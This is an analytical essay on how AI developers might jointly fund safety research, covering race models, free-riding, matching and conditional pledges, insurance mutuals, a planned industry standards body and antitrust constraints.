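The lab loses less by taking computing power from customers in the first case, and from capability research in the second. The better source switches when customers would receive about 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power after the takeoff. If capability research now uses more than about 64 percent, the lab loses less by taking from research even when all its chips could later serve customers. Gan points to accounts from Anthropic in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. Some of that may have been internal use and not capability research, so the comparison is only suggestive.

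Where the lab gets computing power for safety research affects how much has to be given up more than it affects how safe the lab can become. Suppose customers can give up services worth about two months of the takeoff period. If the lab moves their computing power into safety research, mostly early on, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous scenario. Letting the lab cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Acting early helps because safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, and because customers get less value from the chips while the models are still relatively weak.

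The 25 percent difference also makes crowding out more harmful. Suppose a government pays for safety research that a developer was about to do, and the developer uses the computing power it saves to train stronger models. The public research must then reduce the hazard by 25 percent more than the research it replaced to leave the overall risk unchanged. If the developer uses that computing power to serve customers instead, the public research only has to reduce the hazard by as much as the research it replaced.

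Organisers usually can't tell what a developer will give up to donate computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government's AI Biosecurity Lab large amounts of computing credit, but the headline figures don't show whether the companies will train their next models more slowly, serve fewer customers, or use chips that would have been idle, so two gifts of equal value could affect the race quite differently.

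### More money and more competitors

A fund may also give money to developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, they collectively devote more to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

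Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can spend more on both safety and speed, and the risk falls. Beyond a critical number, extra resources increase the risk. By that point the firms are racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

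If a developer would have paid for safety work anyway, a grant that it must spend on that work can have the same effect as extra general resources. Such a grant might therefore help in an industry of three companies but do harm in one of ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't claim to know which case the real industry resembles.

They are more hopeful about a developer that sets an example. If one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, they expect its rivals to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. In the baseline, a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed. If the lab almost stops its capability research, the others reduce their share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same restraint by every lab would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals would respond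 to a small slowdown by speeding up.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that fear of catastrophe doesn't slow a race at all. In the paper, two players race for AGI, and a disaster would ruin both whichever one caused it. Each expects the same loss whether it waits or goes first, so the loss doesn't affect its decision, and making the disaster worse wouldn't delay either player.

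If Tan is right, developers show no restraint that safety research could weaken, so risk compensation isn't a serious worry. Tan's argument assumes that a rival will go ahead anyway, so waiting doesn't make the world safer. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down does reduce the chance of catastrophe, and it takes its third of that benefit into account. Tan and Gan disagree largely about whether a developer thinks its own caution makes a difference, which could vary between companies.

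### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's figure of 26 to 34 percent is the most useful estimate of how much safety developers would trade for speed, but it describes an invented scenario. Nobody has measured how developers change their speed when safety research improves. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, whereas the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because the labs would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize. The same is true if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

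The estimate also depends on Gan's assumptions that safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff and that half the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power. If researchers can learn the most important lessons only from AI models that don't exist yet, they learn less during a delay, and a fund that starts early may achieve less than Gan's model implies.

The result changes again with more competitors. In Gan's model, four or five labs already race at the limit, so better safety research can't make them go faster and they would keep its whole benefit, though they start from a risk of 81 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two developers, and five would probably find it harder to trust one another to pace themselves. None of these models includes new companies that enter because safety research has made the business less dangerous.

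For a pooled fund, the largest gap in both models is that they take safety progress as given. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same rate whoever pays for research, and Gan's racing labs can't choose how much to spend on safety. The models therefore can't show whether a leader's contribution would make followers pay less, go faster, or both. A follower might do both by replacing its own research with the leader's and spending the savings on a larger training run.

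The closest evidence on behaviour comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. Players took more risks when they fell behind. This fits the view that competition drives speed, and suggests that a fund might slow a race more by helping the developers in second and third place than by helping the front-runner.

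However, the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. An experiment to test a safety fund would need a disaster that harms every player and a common fund for reducing that danger. Players could see what the first contributor had paid, decide how much to add, and then choose how fast to go.

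## Which funding rules make an early contribution raise the total?

Suppose developer A has 40 million dollars for the fund and commits it before developer B decides. If A gives the money unconditionally, B cuts its contribution from 60 million to 20 million, and the total stays at 60 million. If A instead promises to add two dollars for every three that B gives, B still gives 60 million, A again spends 40 million, and the total reaches 100 million.

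### Matching

With A's promise, each extra dollar in the fund costs B 60 cents, so B keeps giving until its marginal benefit, 60/G, falls to 0.6. That happens at a total of 100 million, of which B pays 60 million. B's own spending stays at 60 million because its benefit is logarithmic. With a different benefit function, A's match might raise or lower B's spending somewhat.

A gets 420.5 million from this arrangement, compared with 409.4 million from committing nothing. A wouldn't choose a much more generous match, because B spends 60 million whatever the rate. A would pay in full for every dollar beyond that, so it stops at its usual target of 100 million for the whole fund. But A should offer very slightly more than two dollars for every three from B, so that B wants a slightly larger fund than A does. Otherwise B might give nothing and wait for A to pay.

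B would rather have no match, because it gets 216.3 million with one and 276.3 million in the simultaneous game. Before A offers the match, B's best defence is to commit to giving nothing. A then has nothing to match and pays for the whole fund.

Varian studied a version in which each party, before giving anything, names the share of the other's gifts that it will subsidise. In the example, A offers to pay 62.5 percent of B's gifts, and B offers to pay 37.5 percent of A's. Every dollar in the fund then costs A 62.5 cents and B 37.5 cents, whoever gives it, so neither gains by waiting for the other. At those prices both want a total of 160 million, which is the efficient amount. A pays 100 million of it and B pays 60 million.

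Varian proved that these are the only rates at which neither party wants to change its offer. If A cut its subsidy to 60 percent, B would want a fund of only 150 million. A would still want 160 million and would make the gifts itself, at the same cost as before. If A raised the subsidy to 65 percent, B would expand the fund to about 171 million, and A's payment would rise by more than the extra research is worth to it.

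B gets only 244.5 million under this scheme, less than the 276.3 million it gets by free-riding. A treaty that charges each party in proportion to its benefit has the same problem. Once A has offered its subsidy, B can't gain by withdrawing its own offer, so it could avoid the loss only by staying out of the scheme altogether. B has a reason to join only if it expects to get less outside, such as the 185.7 million it gets when A commits to nothing. Alternatively, A could pay B to join, and a payment of 35 million would leave both better off than in the simultaneous game.

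Field experiments with ordinary donors only partly support matching. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent letters to about 50,000 past supporters of an American non-profit. Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19 percent, but a three-to-one match worked no better than a one-to-one match. Huck and Rasul (2011), in *Matched fundraising*, found that opera-goers in Munich gave more when a letter only announced a large lead gift than when it used the gift as a match. These donors may have taken the lead gift as a recommendation and paid little attention to how much a match would add to their own donation. A developer's finance department would probably pay more attention to that amount.

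### Pledges with conditions

A conditional pledge lets A ask B for more than a match does, because A pays nothing unless B gives at least a stated amount. Under a match, A pays something however little B gives.

Suppose A offers to give 50 million if B gives 75 million, and nothing otherwise. If B believes this, it gets 214.7 million by accepting, or 185.7 million by refusing and paying for a fund of 60 million alone. B therefore accepts, and the total is 125 million. A gets 432.8 million, so both do better than if A had committed to giving nothing.

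A could demand more if B fully believed the threat. A could offer about 41 million on condition that B gave almost 119 million, and a purely selfish B would have just enough reason to accept. The total would be the efficient 160 million. But B might feel cheated and refuse, as many of the student followers did.

The larger problem is that B may not believe A. If B expects A to pay 100 million after a refusal, refusing is worth 276.3 million to B, far more than accepting. With the offer of 50 million for 75 million, B refuses if it thinks A is more than about 32 percent likely to give in.

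A can avoid making an unbelievable threat by attaching the condition to only part of its money. Suppose it gives 100 million unconditionally and promises another 40 million if B gives 20 million. B already expects A to pay the 100 million. B also has good reason to believe A won't add the other 40 million alone, because beyond 100 million an extra dollar in the fund is worth less than a dollar to A. B can therefore give nothing and get a fund of 100 million, or give 20 million and get a fund of 160 million, and it prefers the second.

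| Terms (millions of dollars) | A pays | B pays | Total | A's net benefit | B's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous game | 100 | 0 | 100 | 360.5 | 276.3 |
| A commits to nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 | 409.4 | 185.7 |
| A adds two dollars for every three from B | 40 | 60 | 100 | 420.5 | 216.3 |
| A and B subsidise each other | 100 | 60 | 160 | 407.5 | 244.5 |
| A gives 50 only if B gives 75 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 432.8 | 214.7 |
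| A gives 100, and 40 more if B gives 20 | 140 | 20 | 160 | 367.5 | 284.5 |

Only the last arrangement can leave both developers better off than in the simultaneous game. With a total of 160 million, both gain only if B pays between about 13 and 28 million. A profits much less from this arrangement than from the tougher pledge, so A would choose it only if A doubted that B would believe a threat to give nothing.

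In both conditional arrangements, A would prefer to give less than it promised once B has paid. After B gives 75 million, for example, A would rather add 25 million than the promised 50 million. An organiser can solve this by holding A's money in escrow until B decides. The contract should also specify what happens to the money if B refuses, because B loses little by refusing if the money then goes to A's own research on the same problem and A publishes the results.

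### Refunds and bonuses for large projects

The secure testing facility in the earlier example costs 100 million dollars and is worth 70 million to each of two developers. A developer that pays 50 million early could lose it if the other never pays, unless the fund refunds it.

In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) analysed a rule under which everyone pledges an amount and the organiser returns all the money if the pledges fall short of the cost. Everyone pledging nothing can still be an equilibrium, but they argued that sensible players wouldn't stay in it. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how players avoid pointless strategies, the group pays for the project whenever it is worth more to its members than it costs.

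In *Voluntary contribution games*, Bagnoli and McKee (1991) tested this rule in the laboratory and found that groups usually raised enough for the project, with pledges adding up to roughly its cost. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) found that a money-back guarantee increased contributions, as it did in List and Lucking-Reiley's fundraising letters.

Refunds protect early pledgers from loss but don't reward them for pledging. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed also paying pledgers a bonus if too few people pledge. Suppose a foundation asks developers A and B to pledge 50 million each for the facility. If only one signs, the foundation returns its pledge with a bonus of 2 million. If B signs, A gains 20 million by signing too. If B doesn't, A gains the 2 million bonus by signing. A therefore does best to sign whatever B does,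 and the same is true of B, so both sign and the foundation pays no bonus.

The seed money in the earlier version of this example had to exceed 30 million. The bonus requires only a credible promise of 2 million, so it is far cheaper if the foundation has judged the developers' interest correctly. If B turns out to value the facility at only 40 million, B won't sign, the project fails and the foundation owes A the bonus. If there were three developers and any two pledges were enough to build the facility, each would again have a reason to let the other two pay.

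In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested a version that suits a fund looking for a leader, in which only people who pledged early could receive a bonus if the campaign failed. Bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more, and limiting them to early pledgers worked as well as offering them to everyone and cost less. The participants were again playing for small sums with known payoffs. A developer might also be embarrassed to collect a bonus for a failed safety project, which would weaken the incentive.

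Like seed money, these rules suit large, indivisible projects. An organiser could split a fund that makes many small grants into stages, each with its own target, but a developer might then skip the first stage, hoping others will pay for it.

### Duties that fall on one party

Governments can legally require companies to contribute instead of relying on voluntary gifts. A small levy may only replace gifts the companies already make, as with the taxes discussed earlier. Requiring one company to contribute can also lead another to contribute less.

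In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer first chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the finished product's safety.

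Suppose a developer and a specialist each earn 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2. Now a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 1.6. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer now knows that even if it adds nothing, the specialist will still have to reach 1.6.

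| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe, while the stronger pair of duties makes it safer and earns both companies more, because each can now rely on the other to do its part. This example keeps the companies' shares of the revenue fixed. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over those shares and found that the weak rule could backfire in a wide range of cases.

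The same thing can happen in a research fund if the law requires a minimum total instead of a fixed payment. Suppose B values the fund at only 30 ln G, so that A, if it leads, pays the full 100 million. A new law then requires B to top the fund up to at least 40 million. A now gets 368.9 million if it commits nothing and leaves B to pay, compared with 360.5 million if it pays for everything, so the total falls from 100 million to 40 million. If the law had instead made B pay 40 million whatever A did, A would have added 60 million and the total would have stayed at 100 million.

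A levy on both developers could raise the total. If A owed 140 million and B owed 20 million, both would be better off than in the simultaneous game, and neither could undercut the other. The government would need a formula that came close to those amounts without knowing what the research was worth to each company.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) makes a more unusual proposal, in which a regulator helps labs share computing power, data and some technical discoveries. The regulator would charge a fee on each deal, equal to the expected harm from the extra speed it brings, and spend the money on alignment research. Labs would not have to take part, but Kapelko assumes that negotiating and checking such deals without help is expensive.

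The fee must therefore be lower than both the cost of arranging the deal privately and the value of the deal. If two labs would gain 100 million dollars from a deal and could arrange it themselves for 30 million, they would pay a fee of 20 million but not one of 50 million. The expected harm may exceed that limit, possibly by a lot if catastrophe is likely. The scheme also fails if too much of the research helps labs build stronger models. Kapelko proves that adding more deals can't make it work in that case, because each one speeds up the race by more than it improves safety. Nobody has tried anything like this, and the proof depends on a simplified model of the race.

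### An example from the car industry

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit founded in 1980, funds research on the health effects of air pollution. For most of its history, the US Environmental Protection Agency has provided about half of its core budget, and the motor vehicle industry, which the agency regulates, has provided the other half. The companies reportedly divide their half according to their US vehicle sales.

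An equal split can work like a one-for-one match. If each side pays only as much as the other, a million dollars withheld by one side costs the fund two million. If A and B paid equal halves, B would want a fund of 120 million and A would want 200 million. The fund would stop at 120 million because B would not match anything more from A. That is better than 100 million, but the less interested party decides the size, as in the weakest-link problem. B would get only about 227 million, so it would still prefer to free-ride if it could.

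Dividing the industry's half by sales also prevents a carmaker from paying less because a rival gives more. A carmaker can still refuse to take part, but its rivals and its regulator will notice.

The carmakers also had a legal reason to pay. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has barred them from using emission controls that create an unreasonable risk to public health, so they needed to know how their exhaust systems affected people. Credible research was useful to each company as well as to the public. AI developers have a weaker legal reason to fund safety research wherever no law requires them to show that their models are safe.

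The institute's independence has survived at least one serious test. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute organised a new analysis of the original data, which largely confirmed the results in 2000. This strengthened the case for stricter pollution rules, even though carmakers provided half the institute's budget. Separate committees, not the sponsors, select the individual studies and review the research.

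The institute shows that competitors will pay into a common fund for decades when the formula is simple, the regulator pays too, and the results bear on the law they have to follow. It doesn't show that an early contribution brings in others, because the agency and the companies agreed on the arrangement together.

### Insurers that pay for research

An insurer has its own reason to fund safety research, because it pays when something goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists safety research among the ways insurers have reduced losses. Its author, Trout, works for a company that insures AI, although that company didn't fund the paper.

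Suppose the benefits to A and B in the example came entirely from avoiding accidents that one insurer covered. That insurer would save money whenever the research prevented an accident at either developer, so it would keep spending until the fund reached 160 million. If two competing insurers each covered one developer, each would have a reason to leave the research to the other, and free-riding would return.

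This is one argument for Trout's recommendation of a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. The law would require cover only for catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. It would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it alone owns, since the risk would then stay inside the company. Trout doesn't expect developers to set up such a mutual unless governments intervene.

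Premiums would then pay for the research, and a developer couldn't stop contributing when another paid first. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer that no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. The insurer can respond by inspecting its members and charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when these efforts prevent more harm than the insurance encourages.

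Insurers have often failed at this. Some have underpriced policies to win customers, and others have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. An AI insurer would also ignore any harm beyond its policy limits. If a catastrophe could cost a trillion dollars and the policy paid at most $10 billion, the mutual would spend far too little on preventing it. Like the merged company in the first version of the example, it would solve the free-riding between developers but ignore most of the benefit to the public.

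### A proposed fund for independent tests

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposed that leading developers pay a fixed 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled AI Assessment Fund. Companies that invested between 19 and 100 billion dollars would each pay roughly 10 to 50 million dollars, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

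The fund would choose and pay the outside experts who test the companies' models. Koivula and Tlaie worry that assessors who depend on a developer for their next contract will avoid upsetting it. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Under their plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors could work with the same company only for a set period.

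The formula deals with part of the free-rider problem. Each member's payment depends on its own investment, so a member can't reduce its payment when others have already paid. The fund also grows automatically as the industry does. But the agreement Koivula and Tlaie describe is voluntary, so developers can still decline to join. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the first tranche, which would help the fund open but wouldn't give a reluctant developer a stronger reason to pay.

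Assessments benefit each developer in the pool directly, because its models are tested by people whom customers and regulators might trust. The European Union's code of practice for AI already requires independent assessments in some situations, and a company that has to buy a test anyway may not mind paying for it through a pool. This makes the fund easier to finance than one for basic research, but only a partial substitute for it, because assessments identify problems with a model and someone still has to find a remedy.

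Developers are moving towards paying their own auditors. On 3 December, the companies that had signed September's White House accord agreed to each hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the two will have the kind of relationship Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid.

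### The planned standards body

The shared safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, might eventually certify such auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, but that its enforcement powers were still unclear.

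The three companies modelled their organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the supervision of a government agency. FINRA gets most of its money from its members, and the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a free-riding broker would lose its business. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, their organisation could charge fees as FINRA does but could not require companies to pay them.

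Some competitors are unlikely to join willingly. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, says that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be among the first companies the new body assessed, but could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. The founders hadn't settled the membership rules or decided whether the body would test models itself.

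Those decisions will determine whether the founders' early money attracts more. If the organisation publishes its standards and tests, other developers can benefit without paying. If it also issues a certificate that large customers or insurers demand, staying out becomes expensive, and later members may pay because the founders have made the certificate valuable. The founders' contributions would then crowd in others through an excludable benefit, much as a club attracts members once it has built a swimming pool.

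Outsiders might see the same certificate as a barrier. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

### What antitrust law allows

Any agreement between competitors can raise questions under antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

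Joint research usually falls into the second group. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act confirms this for qualifying projects, and its definition covers theoretical work, experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. The Act can also limit a successful antitrust plaintiff to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund as an example of collaboration through an intermediary.

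The statute doesn't protect agreements that restrict output. A promise by A to give 50 million dollars if B gives 75 million concerns only research spending. If A also promised to delay its next model if B delayed its own, a court might treat that as an agreement to sell less. A pledge of computing power could fall between these two cases, because developers who promise each other to move a tenth of their chips from training to safety research are funding research but also agreeing to train less. They could reduce the legal risk by promising an amount of computing power and letting each developer decide where to take it from.

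In September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California over an alleged agreement of the second kind. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal pact when they publicly supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* notes, but to the companies agreeing to do it together. They would have much less reason to object to a fund that only paid for research.

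The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the work could begin without an exemption or new legislation. Altman is probably right about a research fund, since the law already treats joint research leniently. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about the pace of AI development.

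Fear of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating even when it is lawful. Felstead suspects that this is why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025. The government made the position less clear in December 2024, when it withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Felstead suggests issuing new guidelines that cover safety research. Organisers who don't want to wait could ask the Department of Justice for its view of their plan through its existing business review procedure.

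The fund's design can also lower the risk. A formula based on capital spending requires figures that competitors shouldn't see, so an independent administrator would have to collect them and send each company only its own bill. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a non-profit administrator partly for antitrust reasons. The hardest question is what to deny companies that don't pay. Reserving early access to results or a valuable certificate for contributors gives companies a reason to pay, but the more they need these benefits to compete, the more the exclusion looks like the cartel that Gomez described. Letting any developer join on the same formula as the founders would partly answer that objection and keep the incentive to pay.
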